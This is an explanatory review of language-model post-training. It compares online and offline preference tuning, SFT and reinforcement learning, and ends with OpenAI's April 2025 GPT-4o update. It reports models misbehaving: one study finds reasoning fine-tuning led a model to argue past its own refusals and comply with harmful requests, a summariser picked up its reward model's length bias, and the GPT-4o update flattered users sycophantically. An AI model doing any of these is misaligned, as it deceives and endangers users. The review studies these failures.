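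The usual remedy in robotics is to let the learner act, then ask the expert what it should have done in the situations it reached. Under suitable conditions, the extra error then grows only in proportion to $T$. On-policy distillation applies the same idea to language models, with a stronger model as the expert.

The severe case probably exaggerates the problem for text. Many slips are harmless, and a model that has written a clumsy phrase can often carry on sensibly, since pretraining contains plenty of clumsy text. Swamy and colleagues raise a more basic objection. A driver who has drifted can steer back, but a language model can only add tokens, not delete a false statement. Practice on its own mistakes therefore shouldn't teach it to undo them unless it has some way to backtrack. Reasoning models can partly backtrack, by writing that an earlier step was wrong and trying again before answering.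 A model that must summarise a Reddit post in 53 tokens has no room for that, yet practice improves its summaries too.

### Why a reward model should add nothing

Standard DPO is an offline method: it trains the policy on a fixed set of preference pairs. In online methods such as RLHF, the policy writes new answers during training, and a reward model usually judges them. Online methods generally do better. According to *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025), repeating DPO with fresh pairs from the updated model has given much stronger results than standard DPO.

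This is puzzling because a reward model learns what annotators prefer from the same comparisons that DPO would use. No annotator looks at the new answers, so the labels on them are only the reward model's guesses. If $H$ stands for the annotators' preferences, $D$ for the comparisons and $r$ for the reward model trained on them, information theory requires that

$$I(H; r) \leq I(H; D),$$

where $I$ measures how much one thing reveals about another. Processing data can lose information about its source but can't create any. Both methods also start from the same SFT model, so the reward model has no other advantage in knowledge.

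Swamy and colleagues prove that, under ideal conditions, the two methods reach the same policy. Their proof uses the fact that any policy can double as a reward model, with the log-probability of an answer as its score:

$$r_\pi(x, y) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) = \log \pi(y \mid x).$$

Suppose reward models can express exactly the same scoring functions as policies, and training always finds the optimum. For simplicity, suppose also that an entropy bonus replaces the KL penalty. Fitting a reward model to the comparisons is then the same problem as fitting a policy to them directly, so the best reward model is $\hat r = \log \hat\pi$, where $\hat\pi$ is the directly fitted policy. Reinforcement learning turns that reward into a policy proportional to $\exp(\hat r)$, which is $\hat\pi$ again.

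Suppose a prompt has three possible answers. Annotators prefer A to B in two thirds of comparisons, B to C in three quarters and A to C in six sevenths. Direct fitting gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. A reward model fitted to the same choices can give them scores of −0.51, −1.20 and −2.30, the logarithms of those probabilities. Reinforcement learning on the scores then produces the same probabilities.

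A second theorem extends the result to DPO with a reference model, if the available policies include the best-fitting ones. Neither theorem requires many comparisons or a set that covers every possible answer. Tajwar and colleagues' point that the methods would all reach the same policy, however, depended on full coverage.

Real models may not meet these conditions. The survey by Liu, Shi and Sun describes an analysis that divides the difference between RLHF and DPO into errors from what the models can't represent and errors from limited data. Which method does better depends on both kinds of error.

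### Self-play that reduces to copying

Swamy and colleagues prove a related result about SFT and self-play fine-tuning (SPIN), which Chen and colleagues proposed in 2024. SPIN needs demonstrations but no preference judgements. It treats each demonstration as the chosen answer and the model's own answer to the same prompt as the rejected one. It therefore seems to add two things that SFT lacks, training on the model's own answers and examples of answers to make less likely.

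In a simplified version of SPIN, with a loss that is linear in the difference between the two answers' log-probabilities, these additions have no effect on average. The gradient of that loss is

$$-\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_{\text{data}}}\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big] + \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big].$$

The first term is the SFT gradient. The second comes from the model's own answers, and it is zero:

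$$\sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \nabla_\theta \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \nabla_\theta 1 = 0.$$

Suppose a model gives answer A with probability 0.8 and answer B with probability 0.2. When it samples A, the update lowers A's raw score by 0.2. When it samples B, the update lowers B's score and raises A's by 0.8. Since the model samples A four times as often, the two effects on A's score cancel. Pushing down every answer the model writes is the same as giving them all equal reward, so it can't teach the model to prefer one over another.

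SPIN as Chen and colleagues proposed it uses a logistic loss like DPO's, which gives more weight to pairs that the model ranks wrongly, so the cancellation needn't occur. The theorem shows that practice isn't valuable in itself and that something has to distinguish the model's better answers from its worse ones, but not that SPIN is useless.

### The same comparisons, used in two ways

To find out where the theory fails, Swamy and colleagues again used the Reddit summaries and Pythia, the model family Huang and colleagues had used. They ran SFT on about 117,000 posts and then used about 93,000 human comparisons in two ways. For offline training, they ran DPO on the comparisons. For online training, they trained a reward model on the same comparisons, starting from the same SFT model. The policy then wrote 25 summaries of each post, the reward model ranked them, and the best and worst became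 the chosen and rejected summaries for a round of DPO.

Both methods used the same loss and settings and differed only in the pairs they trained on. The policy wrote its summaries in one batch before the round began, so even the online version was less interactive than PPO.

GPT-4o compared the models' summaries with human-written ones for 600 test posts. The win rates in the table are averages over three runs and come from a later version of *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*.

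| Training | 1.4B model | 2.8B model |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 26.2% | 30.5% |
| SFT, then offline DPO | 49.7% | 54.9% |
| SFT, then two passes of offline DPO | 52.2% | not reported |
| SFT, then online DPO | 56.1% | 60.8% |
| SFT, then offline DPO, then online DPO | 59.3% | 59.4% |

Online DPO beat offline DPO by about 6 points at both model sizes, with the same number of updates. For the 1.4B model, following offline DPO with an online round worked much better than a second offline pass. A single test on 600 posts has a standard error of about 2 points, so these advantages are probably real. The difference between the last two rows for the 2.8B model is too small to matter.

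GPT-4o's judgements might be biased towards the outputs of online training. To check this, Swamy and colleagues also measured how well the policies fitted the comparisons while staying close to the reference model, which is the goal both methods share in theory. An online round after offline DPO improved that measure too, so the offline policy had not fully optimised its own objective, as the theorem assumes it would.

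### Five explanations that fall short

Swamy and colleagues consider six explanations for the gap and try to find evidence against each. The most intuitive is that feedback on a model's own answers is more useful than feedback on answers from other sources. The survey *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026) suggests that fresh comparisons can reveal which answers the current policy ranks wrongly, while fixed ones may not. Swamy and colleagues argue that the labels on those fresh answers still come from a reward model trained on the old comparisons. Given such a reward model, one could in principle calculate the best policy without sampling from the current one. They didn't test this explanation directly with an experiment, and their argument concerns what information the data contain, not how easily a real training run can use it.

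Another possible explanation for the gap is that offline DPO fails to keep the policy close to the reference model. The KL penalty in RLHF is an average over the policy's own answers, but offline DPO uses only the answers in its dataset. If the policy starts to write something that no pair covers, nothing in the data pulls it back. Swamy and colleagues accept that this contributes to the gap, but they cite work in which adding an explicit KL penalty to DPO didn't close it. They also note that SimPO performs well without a reference model, and that both methods in their experiment had the same form of regularisation. That last point is weaker, because under this explanation the same loss restrains the policy better when the pairs come from the policy itself.

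Online training might also present an easier optimisation problem. The simple version of this explanation fails because both methods used the same loss, but redundant data can sometimes make a solution easier to find, just as extra numbers make a Sudoku easier even when the original ones already determine the answer. To test this, Swamy and colleagues also had the policy summarise the posts from the SFT dataset, which nearly tripled the number of online pairs. In the later version of *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, the win rate rose only from 56.1% to 56.6% for the 1.4B model and from 60.8% to 61.2% for the 2.8B model. This is good evidence that adding more redundant data to what online training already had does little, but the redundant data it started with could still have mattered.

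A fourth explanation is that reward models can make better use of varied data than policies can, since the human comparisons covered summaries from many different summarisers. To test this, Swamy and colleagues built a narrower dataset, in which every summary came from the SFT model and GPT-4o chose the winners. If variety caused the gap, the gap should have shrunk on this dataset.

| Training on the narrower dataset, 1.4B model | Win rate |
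|---|---|
| SFT, then offline DPO | 56.8% |
| SFT, then online DPO | 58.8% |
| SFT, then offline DPO, then online DPO | 65.2% |

Adding an online round to offline DPO still gained 8.4 points, compared with 9.6 before. Swamy and colleagues take this as evidence against the explanation. But online DPO's advantage over offline DPO when both start from the SFT model fell from 6.4 points to 2. They find this unsurprising because both methods were now training on summaries from the same SFT model, with different labels. The drop still suggests that a good part of the original gap came from whose summaries the model trained on, which is the first explanation. The comparison is imperfect because GPT-4o both supplied the labels and judged the results.

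The fifth explanation is that separate reward models generalise better than the scores implicit in a policy, and the evidence favoured it. Swamy and colleagues trained three kinds of judge on the same comparisons and measured how well each predicted annotators' choices on new pairs. A score of 0.5 was equivalent to guessing.

| Judge | 1.4B model | 2.8B model |
|---|---|---|
| DPO policy's implicit reward | 0.526 | 0.545 |
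| Policy's log-probability, no reference model | 0.567 | 0.598 |
| Separate reward model | 0.593 | 0.610 |

The separate reward model was also the best at picking the strongest of up to 25 summaries. This result doesn't explain why it did better. The three judges started from the same model and saw the same data, and the separate reward model did better even on pairs from the same source as its training data.

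### Judging as the simpler task

Swamy and colleagues favour the explanation that a good judge is simpler than a good writer. Computer scientists widely believe that some problems have solutions that are easy to check but hard to find. In a maze, for example, someone judging a route needs to know only that it should reach the exit without passing through a wall, while someone walking the maze needs to know which way to turn at every junction.

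Suppose there are 1,000 posts with four possible summaries each, and people judge summaries by some subset of ten features, such as whether the summary names the main problem. Each feature either counts or doesn't, so there are $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ possible judges. There are $4^{1000} = 2^{2000}$ possible sets of choices, with one summary chosen per post. Ignoring ties, each judge produces only one of these sets, so at most 1,024 of them fit any judge. A comparison between two summaries gives at most one bit of information, so it takes at least 10 comparisons to identify the right judge and at least 2,000 to identify an arbitrary set of choices.

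Learning the judge first narrows the search to policies that are best for some simple judge. Reinforcement learning then finds the best policy for the learned judge, using computation but no further human data. Swamy and colleagues prove that, if the available policies include the best one for every simple judge, this procedure gives the same result as fitting the comparisons directly while considering only those best policies. They know of no practical way to impose that restriction except by training the judge first.

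The reward model in the experiment was a neural network of the same size as the policy, so it could express equally complicated functions. This account therefore also has to assume that neural networks learn simple functions from fewer examples than complicated ones, even when they are large enough to learn either. Swamy and colleagues cite a good deal of work that supports this, though researchers disagree about why it happens.

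One might also ask why DPO can't find the simple judge, since it too fits a score to the comparisons. The reason is that DPO has to express that score through the probabilities of individual tokens. If $r$ is the reward for a complete answer, the best policy must score each partial answer by

$$Q(x, y_{\leq t}) = \log \sum_{y' \text{ that begin with } y_{\leq t}} \exp r(x, y'),$$

which takes into account every way the answer might continue. Consider the post by the man with a girlfriend and feelings for a friend. A judge can check whether a finished summary mentions both women. A writer has to keep track, at every token, of whom the summary has mentioned so far and whether there is room left for the other. A simple reward can therefore require complicated token scores, and DPO has to learn the token scores directly.

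To test whether judging summaries is simpler than writing them, Swamy and colleagues varied the size of the reward model. When a 6.9B policy wrote several summaries and a reward model picked one, a 1.4B reward model chose about as well as a 6.9B one. Using a 6.9B reward model with a 1.4B policy brought no clear benefit either. Other results fit less well with this explanation. In Huang and colleagues' study of the same task, a 1B reward model agreed with GPT-3.5 far less often than a 6.9B one did, and Meta also found that larger reward models were more accurate.

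### Where the advantage should disappear

If the favoured explanation is right, online training should stop helping when judging is no easier than writing. Swamy and colleagues designed two tasks to meet this condition, one of which was to summarise each post in two words. Such a short summary needs hardly any planning, so a writer needs to know little more than a judge. GPT-4o wrote and ranked the training summaries, and the evaluation used 6,000 test posts. The 1.4B model won 21.9% of comparisons after offline DPO, and a further online round raised this only to 23.2%.

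The other task used a more complicated judge, which scored summaries by ROUGE-L, a measure of how many words a summary shares, in the same order, with a particular human summary. A perfect judge would have to know that hidden summary for every post, and anyone who knew it could write it out. Offline DPO scored 0.354, an online round afterwards scored 0.352, and a second offline pass scored 0.358. The offline model therefore still had some room to improve, but online training didn't improve it.

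The advantage disappeared or nearly disappeared in both tasks. These are the most informative tests in the paper because the explanation predicted the results in advance and none of the earlier experiments had produced anything similar. But other explanations could predict them too. Swamy and colleagues sampled the online summaries at a low temperature, which makes a model mostly pick its most likely words. The twenty-five two-word summaries may therefore have been nearly identical, leaving the reward model little to choose between. In the ROUGE-L task, the reward model had no access to the hidden summaries, so its rankings were probably poor, and training on poor rankings wouldn't be expected to help.

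If the explanation is right, the gap should also close with unlimited comparisons, because the data would then determine the best policy without a judge. The first version of the paper reports that the gap stayed at 10 to 12 points as the amount of data varied. Swamy and colleagues infer that their dataset was far too small to show the gap closing. The later version omits this experiment and reports a gap of about 6 points on the full dataset.

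### A rival explanation

Razin and colleagues (2026), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, agree that separate reward models often judge better than the scores implicit in a policy, but give a different reason. In their theory and experiments, implicit reward models rely more than separate ones on superficial cues in an answer's particular tokens, so they often do worse when the wording changes, and sometimes even on answers like those in training.

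They dispute the idea that an implicit reward model struggles because it must be able to write as well as judge. A model can judge answers well without being able to write them, because DPO's implicit reward depends on how much more likely an answer has become since training began, not on how likely it is. Suppose training raises the probability of a correct proof from one in a billion to one in a hundred million and leaves the probability of an incorrect proof unchanged. The model now ranks the correct proof higher, although it will almost never write it.

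If Razin and colleagues are right, a developer still has reason to train a separate reward model, but the gap in prediction between the three judges is no longer good evidence that judging is simpler than writing. An implicit reward model that relied less on particular tokens might then match a separate one. On Swamy and colleagues' account, by contrast, any method that fits the writer directly will need more data.

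### Longer tasks and the cost of practice

Swamy and colleagues expect online training to have a larger advantage in tasks that require long-range planning, such as acting as an agent over many steps. These tasks also require the most resources to practice, because each attempt can involve many searches or other actions. For that reason, *OffSeeker* (2026) uses offline DPO to train a research agent. Its developers had the SFT model make several attempts at each task, scored them, and kept about 21,000 pairs in which one attempt scored higher.

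This training is offline, but the pairs come from the model's own attempts, collected before DPO begins. It is therefore closer to the single batch in the Reddit experiment than to DPO on other models' answers. *Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) also accepts that online methods may often do better, but argues that offline methods are still worth studying, especially those that go beyond the original DPO. Training on a model's own attempts is also still limited by what the model produces, as *Large Language Model Post-Training* notes.

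### Learning a judge from demonstrations

The Reddit experiment mainly compares online with offline preference tuning, both of which used the human comparisons. Going from SFT to offline DPO added about 24 points to the win rate at each model size, and training a judge first added about 6 more. The information-theory puzzle doesn't arise for the larger gain, because that step introduced new human data.

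The argument about judges does carry over to SFT, because SFT also fits the writer directly. If a simple standard explains why experts write as they do, a developer could try to learn that standard from the demonstrations and then train the model to meet it. This is inverse reinforcement learning, which Ng and Russell described in 2000. It looks for a reward under which the expert's behaviour would be optimal. In a common form, each update to the reward model follows

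$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_{\text{data}}}\big[\nabla_\phi r_\phi(x, y)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_r}\big[\nabla_\phi r_\phi(x, y)\big],$$

where $\pi_r$ is the best policy for the current reward. The update raises the scores of the demonstrations and lowers those of the model's own answers. The policy then trains on the new scores, and the cycle repeats until the reward model can no longer tell the two apart.

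If the reward is the policy's own log-probability, the second term vanishes, as it did in the simplified version of SPIN, and the procedure reduces to SFT. Inverse reinforcement learning can therefore improve on SFT only if the judge differs from the writer in some useful way, such as being simpler. Swamy and colleagues cite 2024 papers by Sun and van der Schaar and by Wulfmeier and colleagues as evidence that inverse reinforcement learning outperforms ordinary next-token training.

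Those results count against the claim that a model needs preference pairs, since a learned judge and practice improved the model using demonstrations alone. But a judge trained this way learns only what separates the demonstrations from the model's answers, so it can't rank some demonstrations above others. If one in ten demonstrations names Zuma as president, the judge can't distinguish the experts from a policy that names him equally often. An annotator who compares an answer naming Zuma with one naming the correct president can say which is right.

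## Does supervised fine-tuning memorise while reinforcement learning generalises?

A popular argument for a second stage is that SFT makes a model memorise its examples, while reinforcement learning teaches it rules that apply elsewhere. *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) provides the best-known evidence for this. Later experiments have weakened the claim considerably, because SFT also generalises when the prompts vary, the demonstrations are good and training lasts long enough. There is better evidence that reinforcement learning does less damage than SFT to what a model could already do. But nearly all of these experiments use tasks with checkable answers, and it is much less clear that the results hold for human preferences.

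### A card game and a walk through New York

In Chu and colleagues' card game, the model sees four playing cards and must write an equation that equals 24, using each card once. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 during training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test, where the prompt stated the new rule. With an ace, a 3, a 6 and a king, one correct answer under the old rule is 3 × 10 − 6 × 1. With the king worth 13, that equation gives 33, so the model needs a different one, such as (13 − 1) × 6 ÷ 3.

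The other task was to follow directions through city streets. The model trained with compass directions such as "northeast" and was then tested with relative ones such as "slightly left". Both tasks came in a text version and an image version. In separate tests, the researchers kept the rules the same and changed the images. They trained the model on cards from black suits and tested it on red ones, or trained it on routes in New York and tested it on routes in nine cities.

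Chu and colleagues first trained Meta's Llama 3.2 Vision 11B with SFT, then continued from that checkpoint with either more SFT or PPO, using the same amount of computation for each. A program checked the answers, so there was no reward model. The table shows percentage scores under the changed conditions. For changed directions, the scores count correct steps instead of completed routes.

| What changed in the test | Starting checkpoint | More SFT | Reinforcement learning |
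|---|---|---|---|
| Card values (text) | 11.5 | 3.4 | 15.0 |
| Card values (images) | 11.2 | 5.6 | 14.2 |
| Directions (text) | 80.8 | 1.3 | 91.8 |
| Directions (images) | 35.7 | 2.5 | 45.0 |
| Card colour (images) | 23.6 | 13.7 | 41.2 |
| City (images) | 16.7 | 11.1 | 77.8 |

Under the training conditions, SFT performed roughly as well as reinforcement learning except in the image version of the card game, where no SFT run exceeded 30%.

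SFT's losses are more striking than most of reinforcement learning's gains. With new card values, reinforcement learning added only 3 or 4 points, and the model still failed about 85% of the time. The largest gain was in new cities, on a benchmark with only 18 routes. In the text version of the navigation task, the starting checkpoint chose the right relative direction 80.8% of the time, and further SFT nearly eliminated that ability. Much of the gap between the two methods therefore comes from SFT removing a skill the model already had.

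Reinforcement learning's gains also depended on retries. In the card game, the program returned a message when the model's equation was wrong, and the model could try again. With ten rounds of checking, the score under the new rule rose by 5.99 points, compared with 0.48 for a single round. Chu and colleagues also ran SFT on examples that included mistakes and the program's messages. The model still failed under the new rule, so they attributed the failure to SFT itself rather than the data.

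They found that reinforcement learning needed some SFT first. When they applied it directly to the base model in the text card game, every run failed because the model wrote long, rambling answers from which the program could not extract an equation to score. Too much SFT was also a problem, because reinforcement learning could not restore the accuracy of a navigation model that had already fallen below 1% with the new directions.

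### A prompt that never changed

Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, repeated the card experiment and added Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. In most cases, the SFT models' performance again collapsed when the instructions changed. The researchers then gave the models prompts that stated the new rule but scored their answers by the old one. In Sokoban, and for a Llama model in the card game, the SFT models scored about as well on this test as on the original task, so they could still play but were ignoring the rule stated in the prompt.

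The SFT loss explains why. If every training prompt says that a king counts as 10, a model that reads the rule and a model that always uses 10 have the same loss, so SFT doesn't train the model to keep reading the rule.

Lin and colleagues therefore varied the instructions, using random words for the four Sokoban moves and several values for the face cards. SFT models trained on these instructions did much better with instructions they had never seen. Their scores on the fake tests fell sharply, as expected if they had started to follow the prompt.

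This is good evidence against blaming the SFT objective alone. But Chu and colleagues' reinforcement learning runs used the same unvarying rule, and the reward couldn't distinguish the two kinds of model. So reinforcement learning seems to have preserved the model's existing ability to read the rule, and probably didn't teach it.

For harder puzzles, such as larger boards or five cards instead of four, Lin and colleagues needed demonstrations with written-out reasoning as well as varied prompts. With both, SFT matched or beat their reinforcement learning baselines. Their results show that imitation can pass on a general skill, but the demonstrations came from a Qwen3 8B model that they had first trained on each task with reinforcement learning, and they kept only its correct answers.

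*Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) also attributes the generalisation gap to the data. It studies models that handle images and text, and tries to close the gap by filtering the SFT examples.

### Training length, data and model size

Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, asked whether SFT on mathematics could improve a model at other subjects. They trained base models on 20,480 problems with long reasoning written by Qwen3 32B, keeping only solutions with the right final answer. After one pass over the data, Qwen3 14B had improved a lot at mathematics but little elsewhere, and it had become worse at following instructions. This matched what earlier researchers had reported, but after eight passes the model was better at everything in the paper's table.

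| Test | Base model | Lowest point | After eight passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 (mathematics) | 77.8 | 68.2 | 95.1 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 37.5 | 14.8 | 55.1 |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge and reasoning) | 61.8 | 37.8 | 74.4 |
| IFEval (precise instructions) | 64.2 | 36.1 | 68.9 |

All four low points came a quarter of the way through the first pass. On the programming test, the model's answers grew from about 765 tokens to 22,100 early in training, then shrank to 12,500 as its scores recovered. Ren and colleagues suggest that a model copies the length of the reasoning before it learns to reason well. Repeating examples also helped. With the same number of updates, a model trained for eight passes over 2,500 examples scored 59.9% on a set of graduate-level science questions, while one trained for a single pass over 20,000 scored 46.8%.

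The quality of the demonstrations mattered just as much. When the researchers replaced the solutions with short human-written ones of mixed quality, the 14B model's programming score fell from 37.5 to 20.4. Short solutions by Qwen3 32B, without long reasoning, raised it slightly to 40.3. Long reasoning about Countdown, an arithmetic game very similar to the card game behind Chu and colleagues' claim that SFT memorises, raised it to 43.8 through SFT alone.

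Small models benefited much less. After the same eight passes over the mathematics data, Qwen3 1.7B scored slightly lower in both mathematics and programming than it had before training.

The training that improved reasoning also made the model more likely to comply with harmful requests. On a set of such requests, the 14B base model gave a fully harmful answer 20.0% of the time, as judged by GPT-4.1. This rose to 53.7% after SFT on the long reasoning, but only to 23.3% after SFT on the same problems and final solutions without it. The model trained on long reasoning often began with a warning, then argued in its reasoning that the request might be for education, and complied. Ren and colleagues found such rationalisations in 67.3% of its responses, compared with 6.3% for the base model. They suspect that it had learned to keep looking for a way around obstacles, and treated its own refusal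 as one. Their evidence for this mechanism is a correlation based on matching phrases, but the large difference between the two training sets suggests that the long reasoning contributed to the rise in harmful answers.

Ren and colleagues also compared SFT with GRPO, a variant of PPO that scores each answer relative to other answers to the same prompt. With the same prompts and number of updates, SFT scored 55.1 in programming and GRPO scored 44.0. On AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, the scores were 66.0 and 19.7. The comparison was uneven because SFT trained on a stronger model's answers, while GRPO used only the model's own attempts and a check of the answers. The total computation also differed. Still, the results show that reinforcement learning doesn't always generalise better. The comparison didn't include the safety test, so it doesn't show whether reinforcement learning would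 have avoided the rise in harmful answers.

### What changed inside the models

Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, trained two base models on the same data, once with SFT and once with reinforcement learning. The reinforcement learning versions did better on all eight tests. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, Qwen2.5 7B scored 77.6% before this training, 76.1% after reinforcement learning and 30.1% after SFT. The 46-point gap came from the drop after SFT, so it is weaker evidence that reinforcement learning generalises than its size suggests. Qwen3 4B started at 20.1%, about what guessing among the five options would give. Reinforcement learning raised its score to 50.5%, while SFT left it at 19.6%.

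To find out what had changed, the researchers looked for features, meaning recurring patterns in a model's internal activity. They trained a separate network to describe the activity of the base model and the fine-tuned model using one shared set of features. For each feature $k$, they calculated

$$\text{NRN}_k = \frac{\lVert W_k^{\text{tuned}}\rVert_1}{\lVert W_k^{\text{base}}\rVert_1 + \lVert W_k^{\text{tuned}}\rVert_1},$$

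where $\lVert W_k\rVert_1$ measures how much the feature contributes to reconstructing each model's activity. A value of 0.5 means that the models share the feature equally, and a value near 1 means that it belongs almost entirely to the fine-tuned model. Most features were close to 0.5 after either kind of training. But SFT quickly added many specialised features, which then stopped changing, while reinforcement learning made smaller changes that continued throughout training.

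Shi and colleagues then collected questions that the base model got wrong and the reinforcement learning model got right, and identified the features that were more active in the second model across all the tasks. Switching these features off made the reinforcement learning model worse, and amplifying them in the base model improved it, even on tasks it hadn't seen before. This is stronger evidence than a correlation because they intervened on the features. However, they chose the features using questions where reinforcement learning had succeeded, so the experiment doesn't show that SFT could never strengthen the same ones. Ren and colleagues' results suggest that the answer might depend on the demonstrations and how long training lasts.

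### Keeping old skills

Two training methods can teach a model a new skill equally well but make it lose different amounts of what it knew before. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) measured this loss by training Qwen 2.5 3B Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions or the use of software tools. They ran dozens of versions of SFT and reinforcement learning and compared those that had learned the new task equally well. SFT substantially lowered scores on unrelated benchmarks, while reinforcement learning left them almost unchanged, even without a KL penalty to hold the model near its starting point.

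They attribute this to reinforcement learning's tendency to find the solution closest to the starting model. Suppose a model gives one correct answer with probability 0.5, another correct answer with probability 0.1, and wrong answers the rest of the time. If every demonstration uses the second answer, SFT moves all the probability to that answer. If reinforcement learning rewards both correct answers equally, the reward doesn't favour changing their ratio, so their probabilities end near 0.83 and 0.17.

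Write $\pi_0$ for the starting model and $S$ for the set of correct answers. Any policy $q$ that is always correct satisfies

$$\text{KL}(q \,\|\, \pi_0) = -\log \pi_0(S) + \text{KL}\big(q \,\|\, \pi_0(\cdot \mid S)\big),$$

where $\pi_0(\cdot \mid S)$ is the starting model restricted to its correct answers. The first term is the same for every such policy, and the second is zero only if $q$ keeps the correct answers in their original proportions. In the example, the reinforcement learning policy is 0.51 from the starting model and the SFT policy is 2.30. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under suitable conditions, reinforcement learning with a right-or-wrong reward converges to the closest correct policy.

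Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning*, describe an identity that makes SFT's stronger pull easier to see. An SFT update equals, on average, a reinforcement learning update with the reward

$$r(x, y) = \frac{\mathbf{1}[y = y^*]}{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)},$$

where $y^*$ is the demonstration. Every other answer earns nothing, even if it is correct. A demonstration to which the model gives a probability of one in a thousand earns a reward of 1,000, so the least familiar examples pull hardest.

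Shenfeld and colleagues found that the KL divergence from the starting model, measured on the new task, predicted how much a model forgot. It explained 96% of the variation in forgetting in a small network that sorted handwritten digits into odd and even, and 71% in the language models. In the digit task, any even digit counted as a correct label for an even number, so the researchers could work out which correct labels would move the network least. SFT on those labels caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning did. Forgetting therefore depends on how far training moves the model, and SFT moves it too far only when the examples are unlike what the model would have written.

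They also tested whether the benefit came from making wrong answers less likely or from training on the model's own answers. On the chemistry questions, it came from training on the model's own answers. Running SFT only on the model's own correct answers preserved old skills about as well as GRPO did. SimPO, which also makes wrong answers less likely but took them from another model, caused about as much forgetting as ordinary SFT.

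The same closeness limits what a model can learn, since practice can't reinforce behaviour the model never produces. Gu, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *What Should SFT Learn?*, try to get the benefit of demonstrations with less forgetting by weighting each token according to how much the task helps predict it. A token counts heavily if the starting model gives it a probability of 0.5 given the task and 0.05 without it, but has no effect on training if the task doesn't change its probability. Gu and colleagues report better results than standard SFT in mathematics and programming, without practice on the model's own answers.

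### Leaving out the demonstrations

DeepSeek-R1-Zero shows that SFT doesn't have to come first. DeepSeek trained it from a base model with reinforcement learning alone, rewarding correct answers and the expected format. According to the company's 2025 report, the model learned to reason well, but its answers were hard to read and mixed several languages. The accuracy reward was the same whether or not a person could follow the reasoning. For R1, DeepSeek therefore started with SFT on thousands of readable examples of long reasoning, before the alternating stages described in the first section.

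Chu and colleagues' failed attempts to skip SFT don't contradict this, as they point out, because they used a different base model. Theirs couldn't follow the instructions, while DeepSeek's could already produce some answers worth rewarding. Many developers have since compromised by using only light SFT before reinforcement learning, according to *Selecting Diverse SFT Traces Improves Post-RL Generalization* (2026). The paper also cites several studies in which too much SFT limited what the model could learn afterwards.

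### From checkable answers to human preferences

In the card game, a program checks each equation without error, and every correct equation earns the same reward. A reward model trained on human comparisons sometimes scores answers wrongly, and it almost never gives two answers exactly the same score.

Those small differences in score can increase forgetting. When all correct answers tie, training can stop at the nearest correct policy, but if one answer always scores slightly higher, training without a KL penalty keeps moving towards that answer alone. If the starting model gives that answer a probability of one in a million, the final policy's KL divergence from the starting model is 13.8 nats, compared with 0.51 in the example above. RLHF therefore relies on its KL penalty to keep the policy close to the starting model, as the ties did in Shenfeld and colleagues' experiments.

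The KL penalty may not be enough to preserve a model's old skills. InstructGPT was trained on its own answers with this penalty, yet PPO without added pretraining text lowered most of the benchmark scores reported earlier far more than SFT did. The comparison isn't clean, because PPO started from an SFT model and used more computation, but it is direct evidence that training a model on its own answers doesn't always protect those skills.

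The results on fixed preference pairs don't follow the pattern either. In the experiments with weak answers described earlier, SFT on the chosen answers made the Llama models worse, while DPO on the pairs did not. Going by SimPO, DPO on other models' answers should have caused as much forgetting as SFT. DPO keeps a reference model and SimPO doesn't, which may explain the difference.

The skill of OpenAI's preference-trained summariser carried over from Reddit posts to news articles, so a learned reward can teach something general. It is less clear whether training on checkable problems improves the open-ended answers people ask for. Ren and colleagues used a reward model to score such answers from their models. The base model averaged 0.53. GRPO on mathematics raised this only to 0.68, while SFT on long reasoning raised it to 1.42 and SFT on short solutions to 2.11. The reward model may simply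 give higher scores to the style of Qwen3 32B, which generated the SFT demonstrations.

A model can also generalise from a judge's mistakes, as the Reddit summariser did when it picked up its reward model's bias towards length.

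## The GPT-4o update of April 2025: preference training that made a model worse

In late April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it flattered users and agreed with them too readily, a behaviour researchers call sycophancy. OpenAI had released the update largely because users who tried it beforehand liked it. Training a model on users' approval can improve it in many ways and still make it worse for those users.

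### What changed and what the tests showed

Nearly everything known about the cause comes from two OpenAI posts. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company admitted that it had relied too much on short-term feedback. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) followed on 2 May with much more detail.

OpenAI trains its ChatGPT models with SFT on answers written by people or existing models, then with reinforcement learning on a weighted mixture of reward signals. These cover whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. It also changed how the model used memory and added newer data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

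Several changes to a model can each pass testing on their own but make the model worse when combined. Suppose a reference model is equally likely to correct a user and to flatter them, the reward for correcting is 0.4 higher, and $\beta$ is 0.1. The formula in the first section then implies that the trained model flatters about 2% of the time. If three changes each reduce the difference in reward by 0.15, any one of them alone raises this rate to about 8%, which a test could easily miss, while all three together raise it to 62%.

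OpenAI's offline tests of the finished update generally looked good, and so did a trial with a small number of users. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was "slightly off", but they were more concerned about its tone and style than about sycophancy. The company's written rules for its models already discouraged sycophancy, yet no test before release measured it. OpenAI released the update because of the positive user results, despite the testers' impressions, and later called this the wrong decision.

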